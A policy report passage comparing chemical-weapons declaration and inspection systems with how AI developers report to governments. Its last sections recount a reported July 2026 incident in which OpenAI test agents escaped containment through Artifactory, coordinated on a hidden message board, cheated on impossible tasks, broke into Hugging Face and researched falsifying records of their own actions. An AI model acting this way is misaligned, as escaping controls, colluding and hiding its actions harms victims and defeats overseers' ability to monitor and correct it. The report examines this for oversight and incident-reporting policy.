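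The limits have probably done little harm to routine inspections, where sampling is rare. No challenge inspection has taken place, so the veto is untested where it matters most. But it remains in the U.S. Code, and it could do damage if even a few other countries copied it, because a state hiding a weapons programme needs only one respectable precedent for turning inspectors away.

### What British companies tell their government

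In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to give the government the information it requests and to admit OPCW inspectors. According to Tanzman and Kellman, failure to report could lead to a fine, and a director whose consent or neglect led to the offence was guilty along with the company. A minister can authorise an inspection without going to court, so British inspections do not depend on the owner's consent in the way American ones do. The Act also restricts the disclosure of information officials obtain under it.

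The UK National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2025, one organisation submitted a declaration of past activity for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for other organic chemicals. Another 253 reports covered Schedule 2 and 3 activity too small to be declared individually to the OPCW. Britain sets no minimum quantity for these reports, so a firm that imports even a few kilograms of thiodiglycol must report it to the government.

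The OPCW receives this last group's data only as national totals, so the British government can see which company imported which chemical but the Secretariat cannot. This is the most innocent kind of filtering, because it follows the treaty's rules and spares small firms from inspection. But if one of those firms began buying unusual amounts of a chemical, British officials would be the first to know and would have to decide what to do.

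The number of declarations has fallen substantially since 1998, when 153 organisations declared other organic chemicals and 14 declared Schedule 3 chemicals. The department gives no reason for the decline. Plant closures are a likely explanation, but another government would have to take this largely on trust or search the trade press for reports of closures.

The OPCW carried out five inspections in the United Kingdom in 2025. Three were at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals, and one of these included sampling. The other two were at the government's laboratory at Porton Down, where inspectors visited the Schedule 1 facility and the site for storing and destroying old chemical weapons. The department reports that the OPCW acknowledged "first-class co-operation" at every site and that no issues remained unresolved. The department submitted the declaration of past activity about two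 weeks before the deadline and the forecasts more than a month early.

For Schedule 1 chemicals, the law goes beyond reporting and requires a licence to make, possess or use them, with limited exemptions. Eleven organisations received one in 2025 for medical, pharmaceutical or research work, but only two of them were allowed to make the chemicals. Licensing lets the government refuse an activity in advance, rather than only learn from reports what a company has done or plans to do.

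### China's permits and local offices

China controls its chemical companies through permits and several levels of government. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) describes a joint committee of 17 government bodies that coordinates policy and inspectors' visits. An office in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles the daily work. Provinces have their own offices, as do cities and counties with a large chemical industry. Companies need permits to build plants for controlled chemicals and to make, import or export the chemicals. The National Authority collects their data through an online system. Hong Kong and Macao have their own rules and submit their declarations through the central government.

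In its account of Chinese law, the ministry lists criminal penalties for illegally making, transporting or storing toxic substances, but no specific penalty for a late or false report. It also doesn't explain what a company could do if it objected to an inspection. The permit may be the stronger form of pressure, since a company that needs local officials' permission to build its next plant has good reason to answer their questions.

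China declared 1,450 plant sites for 2022, of which 1,390 were large enough for inspection. It put its share of the world's inspectable sites at about 28 per cent. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025) states that China has more declared industrial facilities and has received more OPCW inspections than any other member. It reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites.

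These are the Chinese government's figures. The OPCW's total of 4,891 industry inspections by August 2025 is consistent with them but can't confirm the ranking, because it isn't broken down by country. Other countries' figures support the claim about facilities. India declared 678 for 2023, and the United States had about 560 inspectable sites when it first reported. If the Chinese and OPCW totals are both right, China has received about a tenth of all industry inspections although it has more than a quarter of the inspectable sites. The yearly cap on inspections in one country probably explains part of this difference.

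The ministry also says that all past inspections confirmed that China was strictly meeting its obligations, but routine visits to declared sites cannot confirm full compliance.

### What a government adds and what it can hold back

Governments help companies comply as well as threatening them with fines. In the United States, the Commerce Department sends an advance team to the area before an inspection and helps the plant prepare if the owner asks. The Defense Department may also help, and the Act requires the National Authority to pay for this help if the company is a small business. National officials also check companies' figures, which the OPCW would struggle to do for thousands of plants in dozens of languages.

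The same officials can slow the system down. When the American rules came out, the Commerce Department told the OPCW that it would host far fewer industry inspections than the organisation wanted, accepting one team at a time with at least a week between inspections. The Arms Control Association reports that the department cited limited money and staff and the need to protect trade secrets. These reasons may have been true, but the OPCW would struggle to tell a real shortage of escorts from reluctance. During the pandemic, China and the Secretariat agreed a temporary arrangement for inspections. In 2022, China received 14 Schedule 2 inspections and one Schedule 1 inspection, but none at its far more numerous other plants.

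Governments can also influence what inspectors write. Germany, France and Japan pressed for a rule that lets the host photocopy inspectors' notebooks at the end of a visit. The Secretariat's legal adviser concluded that the treaty made the notebooks inviolable, but in January 1998 the Executive Council kept the rule anyway. Smithson reported that almost all states were soon asking for copies. She feared that inspectors would stop recording their doubts because the host might bar them from later visits. The copies do help companies protect trade secrets, because they show whether any have leaked into the notes.

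The clearest early example of a government withholding evidence comes from American weapons depots, where US officials refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of chemical agent, citing safety. According to Smithson, they privately admitted that the weights would show errors in the US declaration, which assumed that every container held its standard amount. Her account rests partly on anonymous interviews. If it is right, the United States restricted verification to avoid embarrassment over its figures, even though it had declared the weapons and was already destroying them. A government could be tempted to protect a mistaken industry declaration in the same way.

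Legislatures provide some check on this power. The President must report to Congress every year, in both classified and unclassified form, on the companies that submitted data, the costs of inspections and any claims of lost trade secrets. The British government publishes its yearly report to Parliament. Neither report lets a foreign state compare what a particular company told its government with what the government told the OPCW. If officials left a plant out of the declaration, its owner would still have met the duty to report, and neither American nor British reporting rules would require the owner to alert the OPCW.

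## What nearly thirty years of declarations and inspections have shown

OPCW inspectors are the outsiders most likely to notice when a government leaves a plant out of its declaration or reports the wrong tonnage. They made 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). They also made 200 in 2024, and the OPCW (2025) published the inspector-days for that year (the number of inspectors multiplied by the days they worked).

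| Type of site | Inspections, 2024 | Inspector-days, 2024 | Inspections, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 130 |
| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 200 |

About two-thirds of the inspections go to other chemical production facilities. In 2024 these took about eight inspector-days each, while Schedule 2 inspections took 18. Schedule 2 plants received a fifth of the inspections but a third of the inspectors' time.

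China's government reported that its 1,390 inspectable sites are about 28 per cent of the total, which implies some 5,000 worldwide. At two hundred inspections a year, each site would be visited once every 25 years on average. Inspectors return to the riskiest plants much more often, so many of the others will wait longer.

### A target of 241 and a shortage of money

According to India (2025), the OPCW Secretariat made 241 industry inspections a year until a few years earlier. The budget that the OPCW (2025) adopted in November 2025 provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and a return to 241 in 2027. It allots €33.2 million of the €82.9 million for 2026 to verification. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the return to 241 and described industry verification as a foundation for trust among members. The gain in coverage is modest,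 though, since 241 inspections would reach just under 5 per cent of sites.

Even that increase is now in doubt. In March 2026 the Director-General warned that higher travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several countries might prevent the Secretariat from completing the year's inspections. Inspectors were then slightly ahead of schedule, having completed 45 inspections in about ten weeks. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that by late November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget, largely because the United States, its biggest contributor, had not paid in full. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that she had ordered a pause in operations from 1 December to assess the situation and review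 the plans for 2027.

Members had approved the 2027 money only provisionally. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision on a draft 2027 budget, dated 7 October 2026, before Dallafior ordered the pause. The figure of 241 is best read as a target that depends on the arrears.

Thirty-two states were behind on their payments in November 2025, but most owed too little to matter much. A large contributor that falls behind, whatever its motive, can without refusing any inspectors reduce inspections everywhere, including on its own territory.

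### Late and missing declarations

For 2025, 66 states with declarable activity reported it by the deadline of 31 March 2026. For 2024, 69 states met the deadline, and 21 more had reported late by 31 March 2026. Kuwait submitted its 2024 figures on 30 March 2026, almost a year late.

The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) gives the number of states that declared late for every year since 1997. The number peaked at 48 for 2003. It fell to 8 for 2018, then jumped to 28 for 2019, whose declarations were due in the first weeks of the pandemic. It was 20 for 2023, so 77 per cent of the states with something to declare were on time, and the share was the same for 2024. These percentages slightly overstate punctuality, because the Secretariat counts a whole declaration as on time if any part of it arrives by the deadline.

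China, the United States, India, Germany and Japan all met the March 2026 deadline, so the Secretariat had the data for a large part of the world's chemical industry. Denmark, Iran, Ireland and Singapore missed it, although all four had declared Schedule 2 sites for 2024. Ireland and Singapore had warned the Secretariat that they would have difficulty. States are more punctual in submitting forecasts. Of the 37 with Schedule 2 and 3 plants to declare for 2026, only Belgium and Türkiye were late, by less than a week.

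A missing declaration is harder to interpret than a late one. The Secretariat wrote to eight states that had reported activity for 2022 but nothing for 2023, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. This is a sensible check, but it works only for states that have declared before. It would miss a state whose government has never found out which of its companies handle scheduled chemicals.

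Filing declarations on time indicates that a National Authority is well run. It is weak evidence that the declarations are honest, because a government trying to deceive the OPCW would also have good reason to file on time.

### When exporters and importers disagree

Trade figures are a better test, because two governments report the same shipment and usually have no reason to coordinate their answers. Suppose one country declares that it exported 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to another, which declares imports of 25 tonnes. The Secretariat can see the 15-tonne difference without visiting anyone. It asks both governments about the difference, and they get invoices and shipping papers from the companies and the customs service. Usually one government then corrects its declaration.

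The difference does not show who is wrong or why. Some of the chemical may have left port in December and arrived in January, so the two countries counted it in different years. The exporter may have reported the weight of a solution, and the importer only the weight of the thiodiglycol in it. A small trading firm in the importing country may not have known it had to report. Or 15 tonnes may have gone on to a third country, as van Anraat's purchases did in the 1980s.

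Differences in national law can also produce mismatches when nobody has made a mistake. If an American company exports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 60 per cent a Schedule 3 chemical, it probably does not have to report the sale, because the threshold in American law is 80 per cent. A buyer in a country that follows the OPCW's 30 per cent threshold does have to report it, so the importing country declares 60 tonnes and the United States declares none. Mismatches like this make suspicious ones harder to pick out.

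National Authorities from 128 countries met in November 2024, and their main topics included how best to resolve trade discrepancies and the role of customs (OPCW, 2025). The next annual meeting, in 2025, discussed how to prevent illicit transfers. Both problems persist after more than 25 years of reporting, which suggests that many governments still have incomplete information about what crosses their borders.

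The comparison misses shipments that both countries omit and shipments too small to declare. It also does not track what happens to a chemical after import. If the importer declares all 40 tonnes and then sells them to someone who makes mustard gas, the two countries' figures will still match.

### What inspectors have found

Inspectors often find small errors in declarations and very rarely find an "uncertainty" that they cannot resolve, but no routine industry inspection appears to be publicly known to have uncovered the diversion of chemicals to weapons. The public might not hear of such a case, however, because inspection reports are confidential and the OPCW's annual reports give the number of visits without naming the plants. The annual report for 2024 even withholds the name of one of the eight countries that have declared chemical weapons since 1997, calling it "a State Party", because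 that country had classified its own name as highly protected.

The errors that inspectors correct have some value as evidence. An undeclared plant on a declared site shows that the company or its government missed something, and that inspectors can notice it once they are inside. But inspectors only find what is near a plant they already had a reason to visit.

### Attempts to steal the data

Companies feared that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors, but no leak of company data by OPCW staff appears to have become public since inspections began. Some leaks may have gone unreported, because a company might never discover that it had lost a secret, or might keep quiet about it. Still, the American chemical industry was large, well organised and anxious about leaks, and would have had good reason to complain about a clear case.

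The known attacks on the OPCW have come from outside the organisation. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers whom it had caught beside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, and on an alleged chemical attack in Syria, so the officers were probably more interested in those investigations than in companies' production figures. But an intruder looking for information on the investigations might also have found company data. That November, OPCW members set up a special fund for cybersecurity and the physical protection of the building.

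Demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021. The organisation has since fitted new garage doors and tightened access to secure floors, and it plans to spend €6 million on gates, fences and intrusion detection. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Secretariat also blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. The Director-General told the Executive Council that a successful campaign of this type could give attackers full control of the OPCW's information systems, disable its operations or expose confidential information.

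A hacker in the OPCW's network could read declarations and inspection reports, but not the process diagrams that stay locked up at the plant.

### What Syria hid

Syria's case concerns a government's own weapons rather than companies' reports, but it shows how far a state can deceive the same organisation. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, kept using chemical weapons after giving up the declared stockpile. From 2014 the Secretariat identified 26 issues in Syria's declarations, of which it had resolved seven by March 2026. The other 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared, or whose fate nobody has verified.

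Assad fled in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors look for what his government had hidden. The Secretariat now believes more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. In the year to March 2026 its teams visited 20 of them and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. The new Syrian National Authority handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages. A sample from one undeclared location contained a chemical warfare agent, and samples from another showed signs of nerve agents.

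The search was difficult even with Syria's cooperation. In August 2025, experts from the old programme told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The Secretariat asked the authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but security concerns delayed the visit. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where they were. The next day, they said that someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from the cylinders. The Syrian authorities opened an investigation.

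According to Koblentz, inspectors confirmed a further discovery in May. By November, the OPCW was working to destroy banned munitions in Syria, and Deutsch reported that the shortage of money might interrupt this work. The declared stockpile was long gone, so Assad's government must have hidden these munitions or acquired them later.

Routine industry inspections could not have settled the matter in Syria, because much of the evidence was at military bases that were not on any list of declared plants. By March 2026, 101 states had sent the OPCW an industry declaration for 2024, including those with no activity to report, and Syria was not among them. Syria's National Authority could not have corrected the record either, because the government that controlled it was making and using the weapons.

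The teams that made progress had special mandates from the Executive Council and the annual conference. They relied on interviews, environmental samples and captured paperwork, and the decisive improvement in access came from a change of government. This work also takes a lot of inspectors' time. In 2024, the OPCW's non-routine missions around the world took 820 inspector-days, more than all its Schedule 2 inspections combined.

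### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The Convention's remedy for a hidden site is the challenge inspection, but as of December 2026 no member appears to have requested one. The Secretariat still trains for these inspections, and a 2025 Executive Council agenda includes a report on its readiness to carry them out (OPCW, 2025).

A government with a serious case for a challenge inspection would very probably get one. Under Article IX, the Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

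The risks to the accuser better explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection. The accuser has to name a precise site and give some of the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. The accused state may have up to 120 hours to clean up before inspectors enter. If they find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence, and the accuser has lost a source and damaged relations for no gain. The long record of non-use increases these risks, since the first request would be an extraordinary accusation.

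Governments have also had alternatives to challenge inspections. In Syria, a 2013 Executive Council decision already let inspectors visit sites that other members linked to the weapons programme. Ukraine invited OPCW experts to its own territory, where battlefield samples contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. They published their findings and wrote to the Director-General. A challenge inspection would have helped them little, because they would have had to name the building to inspect, and a laboratory almost anywhere could make a lethal dose of epibatidine.

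Sudan best illustrates the reluctance of states to press accusations. Members have exchanged letters about the alleged use of chemical weapons in its civil war. But in March 2026 the Director-General told the Executive Council that nobody had sent the Secretariat a sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and that it had no authority to act without one.

### Compliance, deterrence or weak detection

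The absence of recorded diversions could mean that companies obey the rules, that inspections deter those who would otherwise break them, or that inspectors miss violations. To illustrate the third possibility, suppose inspectors visit 4 per cent of declared sites a year at random, and a few of those sites are secretly diverting chemicals. The table gives the chance that inspectors would catch none of them in ten years, assuming either a 50 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of detecting diversion when they visit one of these sites. Both detection rates are assumptions because nobody has published a measured one.

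| Guilty sites | Chance of catching none if inspectors spot half of what they visit | Chance of catching none if they spot a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 10 | 13% | 67% |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 13% |

Ten years without a case would therefore be strong evidence against widespread, careless diversion at declared plants, but very weak evidence against a single well-run scheme. Selecting sites by risk raises the chance of detection at Schedule 2 sites and lowers it elsewhere. Routine inspections will never catch a plant that no government has declared.

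Most of the industry is probably complying. A dye works, for example, has nothing to gain from making mustard gas and a great deal to lose. But we believe this mainly because of what we already know about these businesses, and the inspections add only a little evidence. Inspections would matter more for the rare plant whose owner or government has a motive to make chemical weapons.

Deterrence is difficult to separate from the other two because it works by preventing a violation or moving it elsewhere. A government that wants chemical weapons would be foolish to make them in a plant that foreign inspectors may enter with two days' notice. It would build a separate, undeclared site, and inspections at the declared plants would continue to find no violations. Syria's use of military bases fits this pattern, although its government might have chosen them anyway. If inspections do push weapons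 work out of ordinary factories, they make it slower, more expensive and easier for a spy to notice, which is a real benefit that would not show up in a count of violations.

Blind tests would provide the most direct data for narrowing the possibilities. A cooperating company would falsify some records or hide a few tonnes of chemicals without telling the inspectors, to measure how much an honest inspector misses. The 1990 trial at the Monsanto plant measured instead how much a hostile expert could learn on an inspection. A detection rate from blind tests would make the table above an estimate rather than an illustration.

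The OPCW could also publish error rates without naming plants. The sites it picks by weighted random draw are especially useful, because a statistician can correct for the weights and estimate how common errors are among all inspectable sites in that category. It could compare error rates from first and later visits as well. If the same plants make fewer errors the second time, inspection is changing what companies do, although they could simply have learned to fill in the forms.

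Neither measure would reveal undeclared plants. To find them, researchers could search customs records, company registers and satellite images for chemical plants in a sample of countries, including some of the 92 that sent nothing for 2024, and compare the results with the declarations.

Evidence that inspections deter violations is most likely to come from inside a government that cheated. OPCW experts are now analysing the 50,000 pages from Damascus. If Syrian officials ever considered using a civilian factory and rejected the idea because inspectors might come, the pages may record it.

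## What AI developers now tell governments, and what may be passed abroad

The OPCW can inspect and compare chemical declarations only because national governments first collect the figures. Some governments now collect comparable data from AI developers, though no treaty like the Convention obliges them to send it to other states. Whether their laws could provide the collection step for a system in which governments pass developers' data abroad depends on what each office receives and with whom it may share it.

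| Rule | What developers report | Who receives it | May it go to a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Large training runs, model documentation, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Yes, to regulators covered by a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The law names no foreign recipient |
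| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Apparently no provision for it |
| China's generative AI measures | Security assessments and algorithm details for public services | The Cyberspace Administration of China | No procedure for it |

### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose "systemic risk", and it places its heaviest duties on their developers. A hundred-day training run on ten thousand chips would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation on the training compute, the size of the model and the results of its evaluations. Unlike a chemical declaration, this documentation stays with the company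 until the AI Office asks for it.

Developers that sign a code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each covered model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is 5 days.

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on these developers. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and in serious cases ask a developer to withdraw the model. Access to the model is closer to an OPCW inspection than to a declaration.

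Article 78 of the Act requires officials to "respect the confidentiality of information and data" they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under "arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) urge the United States and its close allies to use this clause for AI security incidents, and treat the necessary system as one those countries have yet to build.

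Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the nearest thing in current AI law to the Convention's sharing rules, but it does not require the consent of the developer or its home government. Under the Convention, the OPCW's Director-General generally needs a state's consent before releasing its confidential data to another state that has doubts about compliance. The EU could therefore tell a Japanese regulator something about an American company that the US government had never collected, if the EU and Japan had a suitable arrangement.

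The clause suits friendly regulators better than rival governments. A defence ministry that feared another country's AI programme is not a regulator, and its government might never get a confidentiality arrangement. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which would worry such a ministry most.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This is ten times the European threshold, and the hundred-day run would not reach it. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish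 a safety framework. By default, they must send the office a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

The law exempts these reports and summaries from public records requests. The office may pass incident reports to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies", a list that includes no foreign government. The clause does not mention the summaries about internal use. Officials must restrict those summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", much as the OPCW does with confidential declarations.

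A foreign government would probably value the summaries most, because a company may use its strongest models internally for months before releasing them. But the state appears to have no clear authority to forward the summaries even to the federal government, which would have to represent the United States in any treaty body. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since the federal government handles national security and state agencies often lack the expertise to act on the information.

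New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and largely follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Both it and Illinois's SB 315 define critical safety incidents as California's law does. The state laws require far less detail than a Schedule 2 chemical declaration. According to Arnold and Llerena, they require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary.

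### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, focus on the content a service may provide to the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials can also require it to explain the source, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works.

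The Measures do not apply to companies or research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. No compute threshold triggers a filing. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own use without reporting it under these rules, while the provider of a small public chatbot would need to file.

Officials must keep commercial and state secrets confidential. The authorities publish the names of registered services, but the Measures provide no procedure for sending the underlying files to another government. China's Data Security Law also bars companies from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. If China joined an AI declaration system, its government would control what left the country, as it does with chemical data. It would probably have to collect different data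 first, because the current files mostly cover content.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no general law requiring frontier AI developers to report to the federal government. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would also have overridden new state laws on the same subjects, the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in an article supporting it.

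By December there were three main proposals, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, unlike the July version, would leave stronger state laws in place.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

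All three would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The choice of department to house an AI regulator matters for sharing information with other states. The Commerce Department already collects figures from American chemical companies, and an AI regulator there could do the same for developers. Government evaluators working inside an AI company could also check its figures before anyone declared them abroad. Most governments cannot make such checks at chemical companies all year round.

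Even with a domestic regulator, Congress would have to decide which data could leave the country and who would compensate a company for a leak, as it did for chemical companies in 1998. The definition of an incident would also matter. Unlike the state laws, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did not require actual harm before an event became reportable, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Such a rule would bring in reports of near misses, which are more useful as warnings.

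### Reports that bypass the developer's government

Companies also report directly to international bodies and foreign governments. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a common questionnaire on their practices, including how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

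Any government, including China's, can read the companies' published answers, and no National Authority can withhold them. But each company decides whether to take part and what to reveal, and nobody visits to check its answers. Because the answers are public, they are unlikely to contain anything a competitor could use. They describe a company's procedures far better than they describe any particular model.

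The OECD separately runs an incident monitor based on news reports, so a foreign ministry would learn about as much from it as from a newspaper. Its entry on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, has an AI-written summary and a notice that the monitor does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

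Government AI institutes can obtain stronger evidence than a questionnaire provides by testing models themselves. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published some of the results. The companies had agreed to give both institutes access, so British officials could examine an American model themselves instead of relying on an American declaration. Such testing depends on the companies' goodwill and on trust between allies. An international network of these institutes develops common testing methods, but its members have no general duty to exchange confidential results.

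### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well they could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got it through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages.

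*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack developed. Many agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

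The table shows how the news spread. The dates up to 21 July come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's security staff | Agents were probing the internal network and using Artifactory as a message board | An internal alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Artifactory was compromised at administrator level | An alert after an outage |
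| 6 July | JFrog, which makes Artifactory | A flaw in its software | OpenAI |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement agencies | An unidentified attacker had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | The public, including other governments | An AI agent of unknown origin had carried out the attack | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | OpenAI's investigation |
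| Apparently by 21 July | The European Commission | OpenAI's involvement | OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public, including other governments | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI |

When the Commission was told is the least certain part of this sequence. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) confirms that OpenAI told the AI Office. The evidence for the date is an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, in which a Commission official is quoted on 31 July saying that both companies had informed it of incidents before they became public. (Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations.) If the quotation is accurate, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of discovering the incident.

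A reporting deadline could not have produced an earlier warning that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not know about the attack. But by 5 July it knew that something had gone badly wrong inside its test system. Its staff had seen the message board in June and decided that the test could continue, and they restarted such tests on 7 July, the day before the agents reached the internet again. A duty to report near misses might have led an outsider to ask why the tests were continuing, or it might have produced only a brief note that nobody read in time.

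### Whether anyone had to be told

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to tell California about the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape controls, that it do so outside a test designed to provoke this, and that the deception show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable whether the first two conditions were met and considered the last the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. That finding strengthens the case for deception but is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

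The European duty is broader but disputed. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) concluded that whether this incident qualified would depend on its consequences. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it did, although similar incidents in future may not. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that other lawyers think the Act's exemption for research and testing covers the incident. Their argument has some force, because the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

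Other European laws put duties on the victim of an attack. A company covered by the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If the incident affects several member states, the authorities that receive the warning are supposed to tell the other affected states. This comes closest to a duty to notify another state, but it applies only within the EU and would not have required the US government to tell anyone.

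No rule appears to have required the United States to notify other governments. OpenAI informed the European Union because it does business there. The Chinese, Japanese and Indian governments had no such claim to be informed, and apparently learned of the agents' origin from a company announcement. No government relayed the information to any of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and used its new powers to demand more, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind also received a request. The questions reportedly covered how the companies test for cybersecurity risks, what stops their models from taking unauthorised actions, and what they do when a model escapes.

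Even a duty to report leaves room for disagreement about which incidents count. In September the Commission said OpenAI had sent it an incident report about an event in May, when thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly took control of a German website (*EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, The Brussels Times, 2026). But a spokesperson also confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv). The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids many such disputes by setting thresholds in tonnes.

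### Private investigators

The most detailed outside account came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, rather than from either government. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read messages from the board and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

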